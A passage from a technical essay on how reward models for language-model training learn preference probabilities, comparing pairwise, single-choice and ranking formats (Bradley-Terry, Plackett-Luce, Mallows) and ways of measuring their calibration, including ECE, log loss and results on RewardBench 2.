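The experiment provides limited evidence about ordinary reward models. The paper reports results for one prompt (though it mentions that others gave similar results), the annotators were simulated, and the researchers built the disagreement into the annotators' instructions. The result also depends heavily on the 1-to-3 mix. With two answers from each model in every set, each concise answer would have received 0.15 of the choices and each informative one 0.35, and the softmax would have learned the right order. The experiment shows that a standard training pipeline can fail in this way, but not how often real annotation data are this lopsided.

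The paper's closing explanation also seems to contain a slip. In its example, an annotator picks a concise answer over an informative one with probability 2/5, and the paper claims that under IIA, adding two more informative answers would raise this to 2/3. But IIA keeps the odds against each informative answer at 2 to 3, so the probability would fall to 2/(2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 2/11. The figure of 2/3 is correct for going from four answers to two. If the annotator picks the concise answer from the set of four with probability 2/5 and each informative answer with probability 1/5, IIA implies that the concise one wins a pair with probability 2/3. The reward model's mistake was this step from four answers to two, so the slip doesn't affect the experiment.

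No replication or direct reply seems to have appeared since. The closest work, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), tested Luce's condition on sets of three answers but didn't train a reward model. Eight language models answered 200 prompts, and four others judged the answers. Some sets had two answers from closely related models, such as two versions of Llama, and one from an unrelated model. In other sets, an answer from another unrelated model replaced one of the two related ones. Under Luce's condition, this replacement should not affect the odds between the two remaining answers.

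Including both related answers in the set raised the log-odds of people choosing the unrelated answer over one of them by only 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). If the second related answer had been an exact duplicate of the first, the increase would have been log 2, or 0.69. A softmax trained on choices with a shift of 0.10 would give the unrelated answer a 52.5% chance of being preferred in a pair on which people split evenly.

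Even this small shift may come partly from pooling different prompts, because related models tend to do well on the same ones. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. The within-prompt figure is more relevant to a reward model, which scores responses to one prompt at a time. However, two samples from one language model may be more alike than answers from two related models, and a set of sixteen samples has far more chances to contain duplicates than a set of three.

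### One population, four fits

A simplified version of the Oppenheimer experiment shows how much the scores depend on the data format. It has four responses, one concise and three informative. The concise one is what 30% of people want, and the other 70% want an informative one and don't mind which. When people rank all four, the first group puts the concise response first, the second group puts it last, and everyone orders the informative responses at random.

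The concise response therefore beats any one informative response 30% of the time and is also the first choice from the full set 30% of the time. The table shows what a reward model would learn from unlimited data collected in each of four ways.

| Training data and loss | Concise score minus informative score | Concise preferred in a pair | Concise chosen first of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| *True share of people* | | *0.30* | *0.30* |
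| Single choices, softmax | +0.25 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Single choices, winner paired with each of the others | +0.25 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Full rankings, split into all pairs | −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce | −1.37 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The first fit matches the shares of first choices, which are 0.30 for the concise response and 0.233 for each of the others. The reward model therefore predicts that a majority of people, 0.30/(0.30 + 0.233) = 56%, prefer the concise response to any one of the others.

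The second and third fits use rank-breaking, which turns a choice or ranking into pairwise comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices from larger sets into pairs could give more robust results. Pairing the winner with each response it beat doesn't help. Out of 100 people, 30 choose the concise response over informative response 1, and 23 choose informative response 1 over the concise one. The other 47 also prefer informative response 1 to the concise response, but they picked response 2 or 3, so this preference is missing from the data. The concise response therefore wins 30 of the 53 recorded comparisons, which is about 0.56 again.

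Full rankings record the missing preferences. Each ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and the concise response wins 30% of the pairs it appears in. But the softmax gives it a probability of only 0.125 of being chosen first among the four, because it treats the three informative responses as separate alternatives.

The last fit is the least accurate for this population, even though it uses the complete rankings. Let v be the exponential of the score difference. Under Plackett-Luce, the concise response comes first with probability v/(v + 3) and last with probability

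3/(v + 3) × 2/(v + 2) × 1/(v + 1)

The average log-likelihood is 0.3 times the log of the first probability plus 0.7 times the log of the second, and it is highest at v = 0.255. This value understates the concise response's popularity. When someone ranks that response last, Plackett-Luce counts three independent defeats, one in each round, but the person made only one relevant decision, to prefer an informative answer.

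No single score can get both columns right. The pairwise probability requires v = 3/7, and the first-choice probability requires v = 9/7.

Training on single choices gives the correct first-choice probability only for sets like those in the training data. With one concise response and seven informative ones, the scores from the first fit would give the concise response a probability of 0.16, while its true share would still be 0.30. If the training sets had contained two responses of each kind, single choices would have produced the same scores as the third fit. The scores therefore depend on the mix of responses in each set as much as on the question annotators answer.

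### Pairs can also reverse the order

Pairwise data can fail to teach a model even which response more people prefer. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show this with a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name its favourite colour, and trained it on the preferences of an invented population. Two in five people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three in five rank blue first, then red, then green.

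For each of 2,048 comparisons, the researchers picked two colours and one person at random and recorded which colour that person preferred. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and used it in standard RLHF. When red and blue were the only options, the language model learned to answer "blue" almost every time. When green was included, it learned to answer "red" almost every time, even though each person's preference between red and blue was unchanged.

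This happens because each score has to summarize a colour's record against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that RLHF based on Bradley-Terry in effect ranks options by their Borda count, the total number of pairwise wins, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely on this theorem. The rankings match the initial ones in the earlier example with five voters, so red's Borda count is 7 and blue's is 6. When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

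Green has a similar role here to the bicycle without a bell. Everyone prefers red to green, and nobody ranks blue between them. Bradley-Terry needs a large score difference between red and green to fit this unanimous preference, so it also raises red's score relative to blue's.

The paper describes the result as a violation of IIA in Arrow's sense, not Luce's. This population satisfies Luce's condition for red and blue, because 40% choose red and 60% choose blue whether or not green is available. A softmax trained on single choices from all three colours would therefore learn the right probability for red against blue. This is the reverse of the Oppenheimer example, where pairs gave the right order and single choices the wrong one.

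Duplicates make the colour example worse. Suppose the sampler produces three wordings of "green" and annotators see all pairs of the five responses equally often. Red is now compared with three responses that it easily beats, and the fitted probability that people prefer red to blue rises from 58% to 75%. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding copies of existing responses should not change the learned reward function, a condition that standard pairwise training fails in this example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) considers the problem especially natural for language models, whose samples often contain many versions of the same answer. Giving similar responses less weight in training is a possible remedy, discussed under "Correcting the probabilities".

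Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose using a maximal lottery instead of scores. This is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in pairwise majority comparisons. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery picks it with certainty. They trained a second copy of the language model with a method that approximates this, and it answered "blue" almost every time, whether or not green was an option. In another test, the population's preferences formed a cycle, so that each colour lost to one of the others. The maximal lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF arbitrarily settled on green.

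The simulation used one prompt and three one-word responses, so it shows what can happen but not how often. A maximal lottery picks "blue" nearly 100% of the time when 60% of people prefer blue. That may be sensible for choosing an answer, but it would be badly calibrated as a prediction of people's choices.

### Ranking data in practice

For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The developers then split each ranking into all possible pairs, as *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes, which is the third fit in the table. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so an annotator can supply 36 comparisons by reading nine responses once. But all 36 reflect one person's tastes, so they contain much less information than 36 comparisons by different people.

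The main alternative is to train on the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking, as in the fourth fit. Zhu and colleagues analysed this approach in 2023 under the name K-wise comparison, where K is the number of responses. They found that with large samples, training on whole rankings uses the data more efficiently than splitting the rankings into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) summarizes the theory since then. Lee, Yi and Oh showed that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed if developers choose suitably informative items to rank. But in their experiments, a version of rank-breaking ran faster and performed better than Plackett-Luce on the same rankings.

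These efficiency results assume that people's rankings follow Plackett-Luce. Using the whole ranking gives more precise scores if that assumption holds, but if it fails, as in the example with four responses, the estimate is precise but wrong. The third and fourth fits used the same rankings and unlimited data, and only the less efficient one gave the correct pairwise probability.

Tang and Feng compared several formats in experiments on language models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, and extended it to single choices and to lists of the best few responses. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that another language model judged better than a reference answer.

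| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Softmax on the single best | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Plackett-Luce on the top two | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows-RMJ on the top two | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

Splitting the lists into pairs did worst on all three benchmarks, which is some evidence against the InstructGPT approach, though much of the improvement from lists on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers. When the benchmark corrects for length, ordinary DPO scores 41.2, and the three list methods score between 40.1 and 42.0.

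The experiment also provides little evidence about calibration. Tang and Feng measured the quality of the language model's answers, not whether predicted probabilities matched people's choices. A reward model, not people, ranked the responses. It scores each response separately and has no groups with different tastes, so the data lack the disagreement between people that caused the problem in the Oppenheimer example.

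The method that performed best, Mallows-RMJ, assumes that people share one underlying ranking and deviate from it at random. The probability of choosing a response from a set depends only on its position, and falls by a constant factor φ with each step down. This model violates Luce's condition, because adding a response that ranks between A and B changes the odds of A against B. But it can still handle duplicates incorrectly, because each one can push a lower-ranked response another place down. In the example with four responses, a φ of 3/7 gives the concise response the correct probability of 0.30 in a pair. With three informative responses ranked above it, its first-choice probability falls to φ³/(1 + φ + φ² + φ³), or about 0.05. The true share is 0.30, and the softmax with correct pairwise probabilities gave 0.125.

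With five responses per prompt, Tang and Feng got their best AlpacaEval results when they used only the top two places, and results declined as they added the third and fourth. They suggest that the lower places are harder to judge and add noise. Using only the top places would also reduce the overcounting in the fourth fit. If we fit Plackett-Luce only to the top two places in that example, the concise response gets 0.35 in a pair and 0.15 as a first choice. Both figures are closer to the truth than those from full rankings, but this is partly luck, because the errors of single choices and full rankings go in opposite directions.

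Katkuri and colleagues compared full rankings with pairs on simulated robot tasks. An AI model that can interpret images ranked three to five pictures of a robot arm by how close it was to finishing its task. They then trained reward models on these rankings, either with Plackett-Luce or by splitting them into all pairs. In two of the three tasks, one of these two methods had the highest average success rate of any preference-based method, but neither was consistently better than the other. A robot can succeed at these tasks even if the reward model's probabilities aren't calibrated, so the result is mainly evidence that both methods work well enough for training.

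### Lists don't give an absolute scale

Roitman claims in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that listwise models "learn absolute reward scale". If this were true, developers could compare scores across prompts or set a minimum score for acceptable responses.

Plackett-Luce doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because full rankings, like pairs, leave an added constant undetermined for each prompt. Adding c to every score for a prompt multiplies each numerator and denominator in the formula by e^c, so the probability of every ranking stays the same, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also notes. A network may happen to learn similar constants for similar prompts, but doing so doesn't lower the loss.

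Rankings and pairs both determine the size of the differences between scores, though a long ranking connects many responses directly. When Plackett-Luce is wrong, the size depends on the format. In the four fits, the score difference between the concise and informative responses ranged from −1.37 to +0.25 for the same people.

To learn an absolute level, developers need to ask annotators a different question. They could offer the answer "none of these is good enough" and fix its score at zero. This would make scores comparable across prompts to the extent that annotators apply the same standard everywhere. Economists similarly use an "outside option" to represent customers who leave a shop without buying anything.

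### Which responses to compare

Developers who choose pairs must also decide which responses to pair. Tang and Feng note that many academic researchers sample several responses, score them with an existing reward model, and keep only the highest and lowest. Near-duplicates usually have similar scores, so this method rarely pairs them. A reward model trained on this data has to extrapolate when it predicts preferences between similar responses.

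Including similar pairs creates a different problem if people choose between them more consistently, as the rectangle experiments suggested. Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They fitted one Bradley-Terry score per model and then measured how far votes between related models departed from the scores' predictions. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of the same model, and 1.26 times as large for models of different sizes from the same generation. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct comparisons, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%.

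These figures leave out ties, which voters called in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model but only 35% of those between unrelated models. Counting each tie as half a win reduces the factor for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. Both effects discussed earlier therefore appear in these data. People more often see no difference between similar answers, but when they do express a preference, they agree with each other more than Bradley-Terry predicts. Discarding ties or forcing annotators to choose will therefore change the score differences a developer gets from the same people.

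Chatbot Arena scores a model across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores responses to one prompt, so Bakshi and colleagues don't assume that the same effect occurs in both. They looked for it in a set of human preferences between summaries. The factor for two summaries from the same language model was 1.17, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone.

Direct comparisons seem to be the safest training data for calibrated pair probabilities, if they record ties and cover similar and dissimilar responses in roughly the proportions the model will face. For first-choice probabilities, annotators need to choose from sets of the size and mix that the language model will produce, because scores learned from other sets can be far off. Full rankings can serve both purposes if developers store them whole, since they can then fit one set of scores to the extracted pairs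 and another to the first choices. If the two sets of scores differ by more than sampling error, people's rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce.

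## Measuring calibration on sets of responses

### Choosing the outcome

Before testing whether a probability is calibrated, we have to decide what it's a probability of. A reward model could predict the choice of one randomly selected person, the choice of the majority, or the answer that a benchmark lists as correct. These can differ. For example, 70% of people might prefer response A to response B even though B is correct and A contains a wrong date.

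| Outcome | Correct probability for A |
|---|---|
| One random person prefers A | 0.70 |
| Most of five random annotators prefer A | 0.84 |
| Most people prefer A | 1 |
| The benchmark lists A as correct | 0 |

The figure for five annotators is the probability that at least three pick A. If a reward model gives A a probability of 0.70, that is correct only for one person's choice, among the outcomes in the table.

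No fixed formula converts the probability that one person prefers a response into the probability that a majority does. Among pairs where a model gives the first response 0.70, 70% of people might prefer the first response in every pair, or 90% might prefer it in half of the pairs and 50% in the rest. In both cases, the first response would get 70% of individual votes. But it would win a majority of five votes 84% of the time in the first case and only 75% of the time in the second.

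The outcomes can differ even more in larger sets. In the earlier example with one concise and three informative responses, one person picks the concise response with probability 0.30, but it gets the most votes in a large poll with probability close to 1.

The softmax comes from a model of individual choice, so it is natural to test it against one person's choice. One vote per prompt is enough, because calibration compares averages over many prompts. Several votes per prompt allow a stricter test. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a collection of reward functions instead of one, aiming for the share of functions that score a response higher to match the share of annotators who prefer it, for every pair of responses.

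Some researchers use "calibrated" in an unrelated sense. *InfAlign* (2024) compares each response's score with its rank among 100 samples for the same prompt, and calls a reward model miscalibrated when the two don't match. This comparison doesn't use human choices between the samples, so it can't show whether the reward model's probabilities are right.

### Calculating the calibration error

The test needs prompts that the developers left out of training. Holding out only some of the responses to each prompt isn't enough, because the reward model may have learned what people want in a response to that prompt. If the probabilities are meant to apply to new users, the test should also use new annotators.

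Suppose ten held-out prompts have three responses each, and one person picks a favourite for each prompt. On each of the first five prompts, the softmax gives the responses probabilities of 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. The favourite is the most probable response twice, the second most probable once and the least probable twice. On each of the other five prompts, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, and the favourite is the most probable response twice, the second most probable twice and the least probable once.

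This gives 30 predictions. To check them, we sort them into ten bins of equal width, five of which are empty here. In each of the other five, we compare the average prediction with how often people picked the responses in that bin.

| Bin | Predictions | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 5 | 0.13 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 10 | 0.225 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.025 |
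| 0.3–0.4 | 5 | 0.32 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 5 | 0.45 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 5 | 0.65 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.25 |

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against average prediction. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here the lowest predictions are too low and the highest are too high, which is the pattern of an overconfident model.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

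ECE = (5 × 0.27 + 10 × 0.025 + 5 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.25) / 30 = 0.117

This ECE depends on the choice of bins. With only two bins, above and below 0.5, the same data give 0.083. With a single bin, the ECE is zero for every reward model, because the average prediction and the observed frequency are both exactly 1/3.

Small samples also inflate ECE. Even if the probabilities in this example were exactly right, the vote shares in bins of five would rarely match them, and the average ECE over repeated tests would be about 0.15. The measured value of 0.117 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, despite the large gaps in the table. With 1,000 prompts of the same two kinds, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.014.

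The order of the responses in a pair can distort measured calibration. Preference datasets often list the chosen response first. If a developer then calculates the probability that the first response wins, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, and a perfectly calibrated model looks underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair in both orders with opposite outcomes. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which tests reward learning on control tasks, always lists the preferred item second, so its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

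### Log loss and the Brier score

In the example above, a reward model that gives all three responses the same score has an ECE of zero, whichever responses people pick. ECE should therefore be reported with a measure that also penalizes uninformative predictions.

Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the response the person picked. With two responses, it is the loss that developers use to train reward models. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each response's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the others, then averages these sums over prompts.

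| | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in the example | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.117 |
| Equal probabilities for all three responses | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0 |

Lower is better, so the reward model does worse on these ten prompts than a model that doesn't distinguish between responses at all. (With so few prompts, this could also be bad luck.)

Both scores are lowest on average when the predictions equal the true probabilities. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability of an event is p and the prediction is q, the expected squared error is

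(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q = p. The second comes from people's disagreement, and no prediction can reduce it, so either score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If people split 70–30 on every pair, even perfect probabilities have a log loss of 0.61, which would be very poor on pairs where everyone agrees.

Log loss and the Brier score differ in practice mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the response that someone picks, the log loss on that prompt is 6.9, while the Brier score can't go above 2. A few misclicks by annotators can therefore noticeably change the log loss. But log loss's sensitivity to small probabilities is useful to a developer who needs to know whether those probabilities are reliable.

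Neither score separates poor calibration from poor discrimination. One way to separate them is to rescale the reward model's scores on separate data, using the temperature scaling described under "Correcting the probabilities", and measure how much the log loss falls.

### Resampling by prompt

The predictions for one prompt aren't independent, because they add up to 1 and exactly one of the responses is the person's favourite. Pairs taken from the same ranking are even less independent. With nine responses per ranking, a confidence interval that treats the 36 pairs from each person as independent could be up to six times too narrow.

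The remedy is to resample whole prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, keeping all the responses and votes for each prompt together.
2. Calculate the log loss, Brier score or other measure on the new set.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two reward models, developers should calculate the difference in calibration between them on each resampled set, since the same hard prompts affect both. If the same annotators vote on many prompts, it also makes sense to resample annotators.

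For ECE, this interval tends to be too high, because resampling adds noise to the bins, which increases ECE. It helps to also simulate the test by drawing a favourite for each prompt from the model's own probabilities and recalculating the ECE. This shows what a perfectly calibrated model would score on a test of this size, like the figure of 0.15 above.

### Kinds of calibration for rankings

Everything so far concerned pairs or first choices. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define calibration for full rankings and work out how it relates to calibration for parts of a ranking. They distinguish three main kinds:

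- **Full-ranking calibration.** Whenever the model predicts a particular set of probabilities for all the possible rankings, each ranking occurs with the frequency predicted for it.
- **Sub-ranking calibration.** The same holds for the order of any k items, ignoring where the others are in the ranking. With k = 2, this is calibration on pairs.
- **Top-k calibration.** The same holds for the items in the first k places, in order. With k = 1, this is calibration on first choices.

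Full-ranking calibration implies both of the others. The probability that A ranks above B is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings where it does, so if every term is right, the sum is right too. The reverse doesn't hold, because errors in the terms can cancel. Thies and colleagues show this with three items. The true rankings are completely random, but the model favours two of them:

| Ranking | True probability | Predicted probability |
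|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Each of the other four | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Item 1 ranks above item 2 in the first ranking and in two of the other four, so the predicted probability for this pair is 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2, which is correct. The other two pairs also come out at 1/2. Every pair is calibrated, but the model gives two of the rankings twice their true probability and the other four half of theirs. Its probabilities for which item ranks first are also wrong. For example, it gives item 2 a 1/6 probability of ranking first, when the true probability is 1/3.

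A standard reward model couldn't make these predictions, because Plackett-Luce gives every ranking the same probability when all pairs are at 1/2. But we can swap the two columns. Suppose item 1 is a short answer, item 2 a compromise and item 3 a long answer. A third of people prefer shorter answers, another third prefer longer ones, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four rankings. A reward model trained on pairs would give all three answers the same score and predict that the compromise comes first 1/3 of the time, but it comes first only 1/6 of the time. Thies and colleagues prove more generally that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on full rankings in Plackett-Luce models.

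Calibration on first choices doesn't imply calibration on pairs either. In another of their examples, the true rankings are again random, but the model gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the rankings (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2). Each item comes first a third of the time, as predicted. But item 1 is above item 2 in two of the model's three rankings, so the model predicts this order with probability 2/3, when the true probability is 1/2. The reward model trained on single choices in the previous section had the same problem.

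The one exception is that a model calibrated for the ordered list of every place except the last is also calibrated for the full ranking, because only one item is left for the last place.

Each kind of calibration also has a weaker version that checks one probability at a time. Suppose a reward model gives one of three responses a probability of 0.3 on two equal-sized groups of prompts. It gives the other two responses 0.6 and 0.1 in the first group, and 0.4 and 0.3 in the second. If people pick the first response 20% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, the average is 30% and the weaker version holds for that response. The stronger version fails because it requires the probabilities to be right in each group separately. For pairs the two versions are equivalent, since one probability determines the other. The ECE calculation above pools single probabilities, so for sets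 of three or more it tests only the weaker version.

### Tests on films and political parties

Thies and colleagues tested these ideas on label ranking, where a model predicts the ranking of a fixed list of items for each person or case. One dataset has survey answers from 170 people, which the model uses to predict how each person ranks six German political parties. Another has 602 rankings of 15 films. They also used datasets that other researchers had adapted from classification tasks.

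They compared five kinds of model:

- Plackett-Luce, with scores from a small neural network.
- A Mallows model, which starts from one underlying ranking, as Mallows-RMJ does.
- A classifier that treats each full ranking as a separate class.
- Pairwise comparison, which trains a separate classifier for every pair of items and then adjusts its probabilities on data.
- A version that converts these pairwise probabilities into Plackett-Luce scores.

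Separate classifiers for each pair gave the best pairwise calibration on the film and party datasets. Converting their probabilities into Plackett-Luce scores made calibration poor, even for pairs. Ordinary Plackett-Luce and Mallows models were also generally poorly calibrated, although most models did well on small datasets with few possible rankings.

The conversion loses information because it replaces many probabilities with a few scores. Six parties have 15 pairwise probabilities but only five independent score differences, and 15 films have 105 probabilities but only 14 differences. In the earlier example with A, a revised version A′ and an unrelated response B, the true probabilities were 0.67 for A′ over A, 0.56 for A′ over B and 0.50 for A over B. The algorithm that Thies and colleagues used finds the Bradley-Terry scores that match each item's expected number of wins. Those scores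 imply probabilities of 0.63, 0.60 and 0.46 for the same three pairs, so the conversion makes all three wrong.

This experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from people's preferences violating Bradley-Terry, because the classifiers for different pairs also make separate errors, particularly with only 170 people in the survey, and the conversion may spread those errors to other pairs. A reward model avoids the conversion because developers train it on Bradley-Terry from the start, but it still has only one score per response.

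### Why ECE shrinks on long rankings

For rankings of more than four items, almost all of the models had an ECE close to zero, even when they were clearly miscalibrated on pairs and triples. Thies and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible rankings. Five items have 120 possible rankings, with an average probability of 0.008, so a model that doubled the probability of a typical ranking would be off by only about 0.008.

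The ECE can't exceed 2 divided by the number of alternatives, however bad the model is. In any bin, the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency can't be larger than their sum. Averaged over all predictions, the prediction and the frequency each equal 1 divided by the number of alternatives.

| Prediction | Alternatives | Highest possible ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of a pair | 2 | 1 |
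| First choice from 4 responses | 4 | 0.5 |
| First choice from 16 responses | 16 | 0.125 |
| Full ranking of 4 responses | 24 | 0.083 |
| Full ranking of 5 responses | 120 | 0.017 |
| Full ranking of 9 responses | 362,880 | 0.000006 |

An ECE of 0.1 would be a moderate error for pairs but close to the worst possible result for predicting the first choice among sixteen responses. ECE values from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and a drop in ECE as developers add samples isn't evidence that the reward model has become better calibrated.

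Thies and colleagues tried to limit the problem by counting only the most common rankings, which made up 95% of the data. This didn't help much. The film dataset contains 260 different rankings, and if 200 remain, the average error still can't be more than 0.01. They suggest measures based on the ratio between predicted and observed probabilities instead of the difference, but leave a systematic comparison to future work.

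They advise starting with pairs, because a model that is calibrated on longer rankings is also calibrated on pairs. If the ECE on pairs is high, for example above 0.1, the model can't be calibrated on longer rankings, so there is no need to test them. If the ECE is acceptable, developers can move on to triples and then to longer rankings.

The advice doesn't apply to developers who only need first choices, since a model can be calibrated on first choices and miscalibrated on pairs. They should test first choices directly, on sets of the size they plan to use. Log loss is also useful here because, unlike ECE, it doesn't shrink as the number of alternatives grows. Equal probabilities for sixteen responses give a log loss of 2.77, compared with 0.69 for two.

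### What RewardBench 2 measures

For reward models, Thies and colleagues used *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built to measure accuracy. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories, and about 70% of them are previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of the categories, each prompt comes with one "chosen" response and three "rejected" ones. The responses come from 20 language models, except for some that people wrote.

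| Category | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models both judge it accurate | Both judge them inaccurate |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Passes an automatic check, such as not using the letter "u" | Fail the check |
| Math | 183 | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the user's question | Answer a slightly different question |

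Malik and colleagues checked every example by hand in Math, Safety and Precise Instruction Following. For Factuality they checked a sample, and for Focus they checked the method instead of each response.

The sixth category, Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences among the correct answers. Thies and colleagues left this category out because it doesn't fit the format of one correct response out of four. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also excludes Ties from its tests of language models as judges, and reports 1,763 remaining prompts. Excluding Ties makes sense for measuring first choices, but it removes the part of the benchmark where a question has several equally good answers.

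Malik and colleagues chose correctness over human preferences because preferences are subjective. The labels therefore don't show how many people would pick the chosen response. In a Factuality example about the two main formats of cricket, the rejected responses contain small errors, often deep in the text, that many readers would miss. If 50% of people would pick the accurate response from the set of four, a reward model that gives it a probability of 0.50 is calibrated for human choices. On the benchmark, the model would look underconfident, since the accurate response is always the right answer.

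### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues took all the Bradley-Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard. For each prompt, they converted the four responses' scores into each response's probability of being the correct one. They then pooled the 7,052 predictions from all prompts and all four positions and calculated the ECE with ten equal-width bins.

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, but a model could still do well on one measure and less well on the other. Among the categories, calibration correlated most strongly with Focus and Safety, and most weakly with Math and Precise Instruction Following.

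Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in Focus and Safety, so a reward model's confidence can track the quality of a response more closely. In Math and Precise Instruction Following, a single small mistake can make a response wrong. This is plausible, but the sizes of the categories may explain part of the pattern. Focus and Safety supply 54% of the prompts in the pooled ECE, while Math and Precise Instruction Following supply 19%. A model's results on Focus and Safety therefore affect its ECE more, which would produce some extra correlation even if all categories behaved the same way. Calculating ECE separately for each category would show which explanation is right.

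The link between accuracy and calibration also depends partly on the labels. If a reward model always scores the correct response highest, multiplying its scores by larger and larger numbers brings its ECE on *RewardBench 2* toward zero. This scaling would also make the model badly overconfident about human choices wherever people disagree. Good calibration on the benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a model's probabilities match how often people agree with it.

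There is also an unresolved question about the formula. The paper's appendix gives the probability of response i as

r(i) / Σ r(j), summing over the four responses

where r is the reward model's score. The Plackett-Luce model needs e^r in place of r. Without the exponentials, scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whereas the softmax gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Scores of 2, 1, −1 and −1.5 would give "probabilities" of 4, 2, −2 and −3. Adding a constant to all the scores would change the results too, although Bradley-Terry training leaves that constant undetermined.

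This may be only a matter of notation. The main text correctly defines Plackett-Luce with positive values and mentions that models often output their logarithms, so r in the appendix could stand for a score after exponentiation. But the text doesn't show what the code calculates, so it's worth checking the code before relying on the reward-model results. The theorems and the experiments on films and parties don't depend on this formula.

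Even with the right formula, the pooled ECE can miss errors that near-duplicates cause. "Finding out whether similarity causes the errors" covers this problem.

### Comparisons with human votes

Most other recent measurements of reward-model calibration also use benchmark labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains models that predict a probability for each quality level instead of a single score. It groups the levels into bad, normal and good, and compares the predictions on the original *RewardBench* with labels verified by GPT-4o and people.

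| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, without this training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal reward model with additional fine-tuning | 90.9% | 5.2% |

Calibration and accuracy improved together here as well. But the ECE measures calibration on quality levels, so it can't be compared with an ECE for choices between responses.

*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on real conversations with users and measures its ECE. It uses half of the test data to fit a formula that converts differences in score into probabilities, then calculates the ECE on the other half. Correcting the scores this way is sensible when using a reward model, but the resulting ECE measures the error that remains after correction, not the error in the original scores. The test labels again come from a benchmark, *RM-Bench*.

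*RewardUQ* also checks models that give a range for each probability. It counts an error when the observed frequency falls outside the range. Very wide ranges would avoid these errors, so the framework also measures how often a model is both confident and right. In its experiments, the size of the language model and the choice of starting model mattered most. Starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling seemed to work better than starting from the general-purpose models that most earlier studies used.

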